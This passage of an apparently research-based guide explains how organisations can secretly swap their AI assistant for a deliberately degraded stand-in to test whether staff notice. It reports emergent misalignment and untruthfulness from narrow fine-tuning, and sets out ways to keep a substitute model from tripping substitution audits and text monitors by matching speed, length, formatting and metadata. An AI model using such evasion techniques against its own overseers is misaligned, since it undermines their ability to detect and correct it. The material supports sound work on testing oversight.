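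Organisers can also stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few steps and looked for the last one without measurable misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs on insecure code, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. This never worked for medical advice, where the broader harm set in much sooner. They suggest a use close to a rehearsal, in which a model produces convincing bad advice to test medical students but still grades their answers truthfully. Untruthfulness, at least, was separable from the medical task in four of six cases.

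A provider's fine-tuning service may not offer intermediate copies, but it may let customers lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. Using 3% of the default rate on GPT-4o removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was less misaligned at the same fit to the training data.

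The choice of examples matters too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced only 20%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a model's apparent, almost immediate recovery came largely from differences in answer length. Organisers would do well to match their corrupted and correct drafts in length, which also keeps the wrong decisions from standing out. Even so, they should expect to train several versions and discard most of them.

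### Traces inside the model

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on the same unrelated web text and took the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, it produced text much like its fine-tuning data, even when asked for a joke.

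An AI agent given these results and allowed five questions to the models identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models was right in 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

A claims handler can't see activations, so the traces don't spoil a test of staff judgement. They matter more if engineers investigate the model itself, because engineers could find traces that a diffuse natural regression probably wouldn't leave. The result also raises the possibility that the leak assistant carries a slight bias towards leaks and deadlines into every letter it writes. In two of the three models tested, removing such a bias improved predictions on unrelated text.

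Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part in ten. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In the smallest Llama model, however, the extra text also weakened the false belief the training was meant to create. Organisers who add ordinary office requests to keep the model's behaviour normal therefore also weaken the traces, but they have to check that the model still makes the chosen mistake.

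### Control and realism

The best argument for fine-tuning is that organisers know the right answer in advance. In the leak example, a short program can compare the dates in each claim with the decision in the draft and flag every misreading, so nobody has to grade 1,200 drafts a day to find 72 errors. Organisers can also pick an error they can reverse, such as a wrongful rejection that a second team catches before the letter goes out. They still need to grade a sample of the other drafts in case the fault has spread.

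The weakness is that few real losses of quality look like this. The faults that Anthropic and OpenAI described affected many kinds of answer, whereas each handler here would meet about one error a day, always of the same kind. Two handlers who compared notes might recognise the pattern within a day or two, although the same number of unrelated mistakes would have looked like chance. But a handler who misunderstands the clause in the same way would never notice. Because the result depends heavily on the error the organisers choose, it can't show how quickly staff notice a worse model in general. The exercise is better suited to a specific question, such as whether the office's second check on rejected claims works. It would take separate tests to show whether the model as a whole behaves like one with a real fault.

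### Access to fine-tuning services

Few organisations can now fine-tune OpenAI's models for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. The choice of models was already narrow. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that only versions of GPT-4.1 were open to ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

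Even with access, organisers should get the provider's written consent. A service that screens training data for abuse may not be able to distinguish a rehearsal from sabotage, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a very similar method as a form of attack.

Most organisers will therefore need a model with downloadable weights. Its licence may restrict deceptive uses, so a lawyer should read it before anyone trains the model. If the shared model is closed, training the stand-in on that model's drafts could reduce the giveaways, but many providers restrict training on their models' outputs.

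### Keeping the faulty model out of ordinary use

The stand-in writes fluently and may do well on benchmarks, so a colleague who found it on a server next year could easily start using it for real work. The organisers should record in its file name and its model register entry that it is faulty, which error it makes and when they will delete it. Staff will see only the gateway's public name, so these labels won't reveal the exercise.

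It helps to keep the LoRA add-on as a separate file, because it then does nothing until a server loads it. If somebody merges it into the weights, the result looks like any other full model. Only the few people running the exercise should be able to load the add-on, and the gateway should block requests to it outside the agreed hours.

Organisers have to delete the intermediate copies left by early stopping and any copies on servers or in backups, as well as the final file. A model fine-tuned through OpenAI stays usable until the company retires the model it is based on, so organisers have to delete it themselves. The corrupted letters are as sensitive as the add-on, because anyone who has them can use them to train it again. The letters and the bad drafts from the exercise could also do harm if they got into the assistant's document search or next year's training data. An office that wants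 to repeat the exercise has a reason to keep the add-on and the letters, but it should restrict access to both.

Retraining the model on good examples is not a substitute for deleting it. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in their insecure-code model by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on good health advice reduced the broad misbehaviour nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

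## Checking that the stand-in resembles the real failure

Organisers need to check separately that a stand-in is worse by the right amount, that it fails on the right things, and that nothing gives it away. A 3-bit model might spoil the planned 8 drafts in 100, but do it by repeating one sentence down the page. A fine-tuned model might misread the intended clause at the intended rate, but still arouse suspicion because its replies arrive in half the usual time.

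### Showing that the stand-in is worse

The simplest check is to run the same saved letters through both models and have somebody mark every draft right or wrong. Suppose the claims office does this with 400 letters:

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in right | 365 | 3 |
| Stand-in wrong | 27 | 5 |

The reference model is right on 392 of the 400 letters (98%) and the stand-in on 368 (92%), a loss of 6 points. The reference model alone is right on 27 letters and the stand-in alone on 3, which accounts for the whole loss, since (27 − 3) / 400 = 6%. The other 370 letters affect both scores equally, so they don't show which model is better.

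The McNemar test, which dates from 1947, uses only the disagreements. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version for finding out whether a changed model has become worse. It has four steps:

1. Assume that the two models are equally accurate. Each disagreement is then as likely to favour one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin.
2. Count the disagreements, n, and the number that go against the stand-in, b. Here n = 30 and b = 27.
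3. Calculate the chance of getting at least b heads in n tosses. This is p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of n.
4. If p is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, conclude that the stand-in is worse.

In the example, p is about 1 in 237,000. A split of 20 to 10 would barely have been enough (p = 4.9%), and a split of 19 to 11 would not have been (p = 10%).

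Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of letters would lose much of this precision. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this mistake makes the uncertainty look 2.2 times as large as it is for a typical quantized model, with an accuracy of about 50% and a flip rate of about 10%.

The person marking the drafts shouldn't know which model wrote them, and one round of marking may not be enough. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tested an AI critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. If markers miss the subtle errors that the organisers worked hardest to produce, the stand-in will look better than it is.

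### How many letters the test needs

The number of letters depends on the true loss, δ, and the flip rate, f. Each letter counts as +1 if only the reference model is right, −1 if only the stand-in is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the loss. If there is no real loss, the variance of each value is f, so the average over N letters has a standard error of √(f / N). The chance that the test detects a real loss, called its power, is then approximately

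power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ × √(N / f))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%. For 90% power, δ × √(N / f) has to reach 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927, which gives N = 8.56 × f / δ².

The 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of about 20% on a large knowledge test. At a flip rate of 20%, a loss of 5 points means the stand-in does worse on 12.5% of items and better on 7.5%. The formula then gives 8.56 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 690 items.

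That is enough to show that a loss exists, but organisers need to know whether it is the loss they intended. With 690 items, the 95% confidence interval around a measured loss of 5 points runs from about 1.7 to 8.3, so the stand-in could be a third as bad as planned or much worse. When there is a real loss, the standard error is √((f − δ²) / N). To pin the size down to within 1 point either way, they have to solve

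1.96 × √((0.20 − 0.05²) / N) = 0.01

which gives about 7,600 items, eleven times as many.

The claims office is in a better position because its models agree more often. If the reference model gets 2 letters in 100 wrong and the stand-in gets 8 wrong, the flip rate can't exceed 10%, even if they never fail on the same letter. Measuring the 6-point difference to within 1 point takes at most about 3,700 letters, or three days' output. To be sure of meeting Gaikwad's rule that a fault must come within a tenth of its target size, the office would need about 10,300. A tolerance of 2 points takes fewer than 1,000 letters and is probably good enough for testing staff judgement, especially if the organisers run the exercise at more than one error rate.

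Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out test items whose result is unlikely to change. They ran the small Llama model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some added randomness, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips that the 4-bit version caused. This works less well for rehearsing a serving bug, because such a bug can also spoil the routine letters that this method would remove. The loss will also be larger on the shortened test than on ordinary work.

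Organisers should also run the reference model against itself. Kübler and colleagues changed only the serving software, the number of chips or the type of chip. In theory, none of these changes should affect the answers, but 2.4–2.8% of the results flipped. None caused a significant loss. A flip rate of 2% therefore doesn't show that a stand-in differs from the reference model.

If the fault should affect only certain kinds of letter, pooling all the letters can hide it. But testing twelve kinds separately, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test takes the kind with the most lopsided disagreements, then simulates coin tosses for every kind to estimate how often chance alone would produce one as lopsided.

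### Comparing the mistakes with the failure profile

A stand-in can match the real failure's average loss of quality but make different mistakes. To check for this, organisers can collect about 100 of the stand-in's bad drafts, sort them by task, severity and plausibility, and compare them with the failure profile. If 8 in 100 drafts are bad, somebody has to mark about 1,250 drafts, roughly a day's output, to find that many.

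Sorting mistakes by task is easy if the office already labels its letters. To sort them by severity, organisers can ask whether a mistake that nobody noticed would lead to a clumsy sentence, a late payment or a wrongful rejection. To sort them by plausibility, they can ask whether a handler could see the mistake at a glance or would have to check the policy.

A sample of 100 errors gives only rough percentages. If 40% of the errors in the profile are in leak claims, a sample result between 30% and 50% is consistent with it. If the profile has no such figure, organisers have to write down an assumed one and check the stand-in against that.

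An organisation that saved its requests and answers during a real episode can make a stricter comparison, letter by letter. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, did this for 86 real faults in neural networks. They trained each healthy, faulty and artificially damaged network five times. For each test item, they recorded the share of runs in which the healthy network was right and the other one wrong. The same calculation for four letters might look like this:

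| Letter | Real fault | Stand-in | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Theft | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Storm damage | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Late claim | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Both models cause the same total loss, but they fail on rather different letters. Ahmed and colleagues calculate the coupling strength by dividing the total of the smaller values by the stand-in's total, here 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. This is the share of the stand-in's failures that the real fault also produces. Dividing by the total of the larger values instead gives the overlap, 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.33, which also falls when the stand-in misses failures the real fault causes.

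Even artificial faults that researchers had designed to stand in for real ones overlapped little with them. For faults in the training data or training program, such as wrong labels or a changed learning rate, the median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the type. For damage to a network after training, the median stayed below 0.20, and removing, adding or duplicating a layer gave some of the worst results. This is only weak evidence for fine-tuning on corrupted examples over removing layers, because the networks were small classifiers with 3 to 29 layers and the real faults all came from training, whereas most of the documented losses in language models came from servers, settings or instructions.

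A low overlap between the items the stand-in spoils and those the real fault would spoil matters more for some tests than for others. A handler doesn't know which letters the real fault would have spoiled, so she can't notice that the stand-in has spoiled different ones of the same kind. But a monitor that sends the same fifty test questions every hour will miss a fault that doesn't affect those fifty, so it matters a great deal which items the stand-in spoils.

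Organisers also need to know how much two runs of the real fault overlap. If a bug spoils a random 8% of letters each time it runs, only about 4% of the letters spoiled in at least one of two runs will be spoiled in both. A stand-in that overlaps with the real fault just as little could still be an excellent copy.

### Asking experts to sort real and engineered errors

Experts can judge plausibility more directly in a blind test. The organisers collect, say, 60 bad drafts from a real episode and 60 from the stand-in, with the same mix of letters. They remove dates, model names and layout differences, shuffle the drafts and add a short description of each draft's mistake. Experienced handlers who won't take part in the exercise then label each draft as real or engineered and give a reason. Nobody should judge errors they helped to create, because reviewers in OpenAI's study usually rated their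 own work higher than independent raters did.

Someone who guesses will get about 60 of the 120 labels right, and will reach 70 only about 4% of the time. An expert who can recognise the source 60% of the time will still score below 70 in about a third of such tests, so a score below 70 doesn't prove that the errors are indistinguishable. The experts' written reasons are often more useful than the score because they can show the organisers what to change, for example when three experts write that the engineered mistakes are always about dates.

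Taking the real errors only from drafts that led to complaints can bias the result, because mistakes that somebody noticed are easier to spot than the average mistake. Marking a random sample of the logged drafts and using whatever errors turn up is better. An office without records of a real episode can use the reference model's ordinary mistakes, which at 24 a day would take two and a half days to collect. This comparison can show that the engineered errors look like normal ones, but not that they look like errors caused by a regression.

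McAleese and colleagues compared inserted bugs with naturally occurring ones. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs came from answers that raters had already marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and reviewers found them harder to catch.

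Some of this difference comes from selection, because the programmers had to make their bugs hard to find, whereas somebody had already found all the natural ones. The result therefore doesn't show that artificial errors are harder to find in general. Similar selection could mislead an office that runs a rehearsal. If the organisers keep only the mistakes their colleagues miss, staff will look worse in the exercise than they would in a real failure.

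OpenAI's team also trained classifiers to recognise code that the programmers had altered. Small models did this poorly, but performance improved with size. Organisers could try the same with real and engineered drafts, which would cost much less than using experts. If a classifier separates the drafts easily, it is probably relying on a giveaway, though identifying that giveaway may take some work.

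### What software engineers learned about injected faults

Software engineers have compared artificial and real faults for decades, mostly to evaluate their tests. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of a piece of software, each with a small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Engineers then count how many of these copies, called mutants, their tests catch.

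Mutants predict the detection of real faults fairly well on average. In a conference keynote, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just (2024) describes experiments with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more of the real faults, even after the researchers allowed for how much code each set ran. Andrews (2005) also concluded that generated mutants were similar to real faults.

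The match is much weaker for individual mutants. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. *IBIR* (2020) used real bug reports to decide where to put faults and what kind to use, and the injected faults were coupled to the real ones in 36% of the targeted cases. An exercise with one stand-in is like a test with one mutant, so a good correlation over thousands of mutants gives little assurance that the stand-in resembles the real failure. Organisers have better reason to trust a result that holds for several different stand-ins.

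Many injected faults are too easy to catch. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative of the bugs that survive in finished software, because ordinary regression tests consistently caught them. An earlier study of a database system, *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010), found that 15% would not realistically escape testing. The share evidently varies a lot, but the remedy in either case is to filter out the faults that would never have reached users, as Natella and Cotroneo do.

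If the claims office's software already rejects drafts without a clause number, handlers will never see the errors a stand-in makes by leaving the number out. The organisers should exclude those errors when they calculate the error rate.

Faults that people write by hand tend to be too hard to detect. Andrews found that they seemed harder to detect than real ones, and *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) warns that they can make a set of tests look worse than it is. This agrees with OpenAI's result for inserted bugs and is a reason to be careful with planted answers. A colleague who writes twenty subtle mistakes for an exercise will probably make them subtler than a failing model's.

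Training a model on real bugs doesn't guarantee that the faults it writes will cause silent failures. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, trained two language models on 5,007 real bugs that had escaped testing, then used them to write faults for OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. They compared these with faults from ProFIPy, a tool that follows fixed rules. In 20 functions of OpenStack's computing service that all three had altered, the first model's faults crashed the service six times, the second's five times and ProFIPy's once. They caused two, four and seven silent failures respectively, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable.

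The numbers are small, and in the storage service none of the three caused a crash. But organisers who want a silent loss of quality still have to run an AI-written fault to check that it is silent, even when the model that wrote it learned from real bugs.

### Calibrating faults on incident reports

Another way to make artificial faults realistic is to match how often each kind appears in incident reports. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, from October 2026, does this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public software repositories and had GPT-4o classify the failures. Two senior researchers checked a sample of 117 and agreed closely with each other. The fault injector produces faults in the same proportions: 71.2% explicit errors, 19.1% wrong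 or invalid content and 9.7% delays or missing replies.

Basing the mix on reported faults is more systematic than choosing faults by intuition, but the percentages don't show how often each fault occurs in operation. Developers are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce, and 91.3% of the faults in the mix are permanent. The researchers therefore call the mix a stress profile. Silent errors are probably under-reported too, and a company that builds a failure profile from its own helpdesk tickets will have the same problem.

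The mix of faults that occurred in the experiments also differed from the mix in the settings. Temporary and on-and-off faults made up almost 9% of the settings but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired. This is mainly because a permanent fault recurs at every call, while an on-and-off one often doesn't fire. For a model swap, the equivalent check is to measure the errors users would have received, because the gateway's settings may not produce the planned mix.

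### Audits that recognise a substitute from its text

Customers who suspect that a provider has switched models can test for this using only the text of the replies. Organisers can run the same tests on their stand-in before the exercise.

*API-TAIL* measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. The auditor runs a trusted copy of that model and records the probability it gives to every token in the reply. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. For the whole reply, the score is

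z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A score above 3 means the advertised model would very rarely write such a reply. Honest providers also change the text, for example by using another temperature or discouraging repeated words, but these changes affect nearly all replies. So the method first finds the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero, then counts how many replies still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold set by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

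The researchers tried this on two open models, with short and long replies and several substitutes. When 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 ordinary honest services. The table shows the detection rates for long replies when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

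| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same older model, so the way a provider serves a model can matter as much as the model itself. The audit also flagged a service that adds its own system prompt to every request. It did so in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with long ones. Instructing the stand-in to imitate the reference model's style could therefore make it easier to detect.

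The rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 checks whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the service and 100 from the trusted copy, scores them all by how unlikely their words are under the trusted model, and notes where the service's reply ranks. The ranks will spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, so if too many fall in one part of the range, the models differ.

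Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's detection rate over all possible shares of substituted requests. The average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, but about 5% for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The test detected light fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. A fine-tuned stand-in may therefore be easier to recognise than an 8-bit one, although the mistakes in its drafts are harder to see.

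Both audits need a trusted copy of the advertised model, so customers can't run them on a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Organisers who use an open model should run at least one. A stand-in that passes may still be a poor copy of the failure, since *API-TAIL* deliberately treats 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate. An alarm is a problem only if the failure being copied would not have set it off. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, for example, sometimes removed the most probable token, so an audit might have flagged the real failure as well.

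### Matching speed, length and format

Organisers can find most giveaways by comparing only the two models' correct drafts. If people or a simple classifier can still tell which model wrote a draft, the difference has nothing to do with the mistakes. The classifier can use features such as response time, length and number of bullet points. To test this with people, organisers can show colleagues outside the exercise two correct drafts of the same letter and ask which came from the usual assistant.

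To match the reference model's speed, the gateway can release each of the stand-in's replies after the time the reference model took for a reply of similar length. This works better than a fixed delay because the reference model's response times vary. If the text appears word by word, the gateway has to match both the wait for the first word and the pace after that. If the stand-in is slower than the reference model, organisers can slow the reference model slightly for some weeks beforehand, so that nobody notices a change in speed on the day. Sixty people then wait longer for every draft, which is reasonable only if the difference is a second or two.

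To match the length, the gateway can request three drafts from the stand-in and pass on the one closest to the reference model's usual length for that type of letter. It should not cut long drafts short, because a missing last paragraph would be a new and obvious error.

Even a single-character difference in formatting can matter. Zhu and colleagues tried an older audit that compares replies character by character, and in every trial it flagged one provider's Mistral model as different. The provider's replies lacked a space at the beginning, and when the researchers restored it, the detection rate fell to 21%. A handler wouldn't notice a missing space, but a monitor that compares text might flag it. The gateway can standardise spaces, headings, bullet points and greetings for both models, preferably starting well before the exercise.

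The metadata sent with a reply can also reveal the swap, so the gateway has to replace the model name and check that token counts look normal. The MCP injector labels every altered response for logging software to recognise. Organisers of a secret exercise should keep these labels in their own logs but remove them from anything that staff or their monitors receive. They should also ask the stand-in which model it is, since a curious handler may do the same.

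Some differences are part of the failure and should stay, such as the shorter messages caused by Anthropic's brevity instruction. After correcting any other difference, the organisers need to measure the error rate again, because a correction such as choosing one draft out of three may also remove some of the mistakes.

### When the next fault is of a new kind

All these checks compare the stand-in with a failure that somebody has already described or imagined, and the next real failure may be different. For example, an office that rehearsed with a perfect copy of GPT-4o's sycophancy would have learned little about how its staff would react to Thai characters in an English letter. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) found that its injection tool could not imitate about 44% of software faults. In the comparison of 144 real faults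 with 32,002 mutants, about half of the real faults had no strongly coupled mutant, although the mutants came from 31 kinds of change.

No sample size or blind test can remove this uncertainty, but organisers could find out how much their result depends on the kind of fault by running the exercise once with shortened claim files, once with an older model and once with a fine-tuned one, all at the same overall error rate. If staff take about two days to notice each fault, a new fault of similar size may well take about as long. If they notice one within an hour and never notice another, the organisers can't predict how long the next real fault will go unnoticed.

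## Running the swap and measuring who notices

Once the stand-in has passed these checks, the organisers can serve it to staff and record what they do. Researchers have run many experiments on people who get bad advice from an AI, and the results give some idea of what to expect.

### Experiments with bad advice

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, describe an experiment that closely resembles a sudden regression. They asked 100 people who knew the rules of chess to solve 30 puzzles with an AI adviser. For each puzzle, the player picked a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. The software told the player whether the final move was good, and asked how good they thought the AI was at chess. For 50 of the players, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other 50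 had the bad adviser first.

Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Players whose adviser got worse made good final moves 69.6% of the time in the ten puzzles before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they picked before seeing a suggestion showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice must have caused most of the fall. Even with feedback after every move, the players made up only about a quarter of the loss by the end. Of the 48 players whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse individually, four got back to 90% of their previous level.

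Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often wrong suggestions mislead specialists in a hospital.

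Two other studies in Sánchez's review are relevant to particular kinds of stand-in. In one, 44 physicians worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. For some of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The study had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In the other study, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. They typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone but only 39% with the AI. A stand-in that omits a warning may therefore be harder to catch than one that gives a wrong warning, because the handler has nothing to reject.

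People reject more bad advice when they can see the facts behind it. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), volunteers decided whether to land a probe on Mars with the help of an AI adviser. The adviser was always right in the first study but only 60% of the time in the second, where participants had to work out that it failed in certain weather. Those who saw information on the weather and other conditions followed wrong advice less often, but still about 40% of the time. Each study had different participants, so nobody experienced a decline. In the claims office, a handler with the policy open beside the draft will probably catch more mistakes than one who sees only the draft, so organisers should leave everyone's screen as it normally is.

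How hard people check also depends on how good they think the AI is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some worked alone, and the rest had an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and their judgements were more accurate on a scale that took confidence into account. But Dell’Acqua had told them how accurate their AI was, so the experiment measured effort, not whether people can detect a bad system. It does suggest that a long period of good service makes people check less, so they would be checking less when a real regression began.

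Quality fell much further in these experiments than in the documented incidents. The share of bad suggestions rose by 60 percentage points in the chess experiment and by 30 in the mammography one. Anthropic's brevity instruction lowered one test score by 3%. Its routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, so it added at most 16 bad answers per 100. Office staff also rarely learn straight away whether a decision was right, so they would probably take much longer than the chess players to adapt. But they know their work well, can ask colleagues and have used the assistant for months. These differences work in opposite directions, so nobody can convert the chess result into a number of days in an office.

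### Language models under a false name

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers silently replaced a language model while people were using it and measured who noticed and how quickly. The closest is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which 162 people did three tasks with a language model after reading a page that gave its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model than the one they got for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. Their ratings depended more on the description than on how well the model performed.

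Each participant used one model throughout, so the study can't show whether people would notice a change. It does suggest that a model's name strongly influences how people judge it, and in a swap the stand-in has the name of a model that staff already trust. People can also keep trusting an AI after it gets worse. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that tracks people's trust in an AI as its quality changes. In 16 of 25 cases in which the AI got worse, the trust measure did not change, for experts and non-experts alike. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

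### Rejecting, suspecting and reporting

A handler can "notice" in at least three ways. She can reject a wrong answer by correcting the clause in a draft, suspect the system because the assistant has seemed worse than usual this week, or report her suspicion to her team leader or the IT desk. She may correct bad drafts for a month without suspecting a fault, or suspect one and never report it.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people can know an AI makes mistakes and still accept some of them. They asked 198 people to classify pictures of tissue samples with a simulated AI, which was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always on the same type of sample. About half the participants first read a warning that AI can be biased and make errors. After the task, 93% of the warned group and 81.6% of the others said they had noticed errors. Yet the unwarned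 participants misclassified 24–35% of the affected samples, depending on the direction of the AI's error, compared with 15–19% for the warned group.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows the gap more clearly. Students who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated on average that 22.3% of its advice was wrong. The true figure was 16.7%, and two groups who had been told a rounded figure beforehand made worse estimates. But the uninformed students followed wrong advice most often, misclassifying 29% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, while those told that 20% of the advice was wrong misclassified 13%.

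The 81.6% is probably well above the share of people who would report a fault at work. Vicente and Matute asked everyone directly, but a handler has to interrupt her work and risk looking foolish to report one. They also asked only whether participants had noticed any errors, not whether errors had become more common. To suspect a regression, a handler has to compare this week with her memory of earlier weeks.

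That comparison is difficult for anyone who sees one case at a time. Sánchez describes a commercial sepsis-warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. Clinicians had seen many of those false alarms, but none could see the overall rate.

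Organisers should therefore measure the three responses separately. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly distinguishes between people who don't change their opinion of an AI after feedback, those who change it too little, and those who change it but go on relying on the AI as before. Liu gives the example of a logical reasoning study in which a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but no better at resisting misleading advice. An exercise that only asked staff how much they trusted the assistant could miss this kind of failure.

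### The baseline period and the control group

Before the swap, organisers need a few weeks of normal records. In four weeks, the claims office's sixty handlers check about 24,000 drafts, of which about 480 contain a serious mistake. That is plenty to estimate how many mistakes the office normally catches, but each handler sees only about eight bad drafts, too few to judge how good she is at spotting them. The records should also include the number of complaints, the time handlers spend on each draft and how often they ask the assistant to try again.

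Staff have to know that the office runs unannounced exercises, but it is better to tell everyone in general terms several months ahead, outside the baseline period. A warning made Vicente and Matute's participants more careful, so a reminder the week before an exercise would make the office look more alert than it is.

Users also complain about declines that no provider has confirmed, so the organisers need a control group that keeps the reference model throughout. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same people became harsher over time, which the researchers attribute to rising standards as other models improved.

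At that rate, a two-week exercise would show a change of less than one point, but two exercises a year apart could differ by about twenty. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the trend for each model by subtracting the change in votes on other unchanged models over the same months. A control group allows the same correction. If complaints rise from 2 to 9 in the group with the stand-in and from 2 to 4 in the control group, the stand-in accounts for about 5 of the 7 extra complaints.

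The organisers should randomly assign people to either the degraded model or a control group that keeps the normal one. If the most enthusiastic team gets the degraded model, the organisers can't tell whether the fault or the team produced the result. The control group's requests should pass through the same gateway, with the same delays and formatting, so that the quality of the answers is the only difference. The colleagues who log complaints shouldn't know who is in which group. If the control group's answers get worse too, the provider may have a real fault, and the organisers should stop the exercise.

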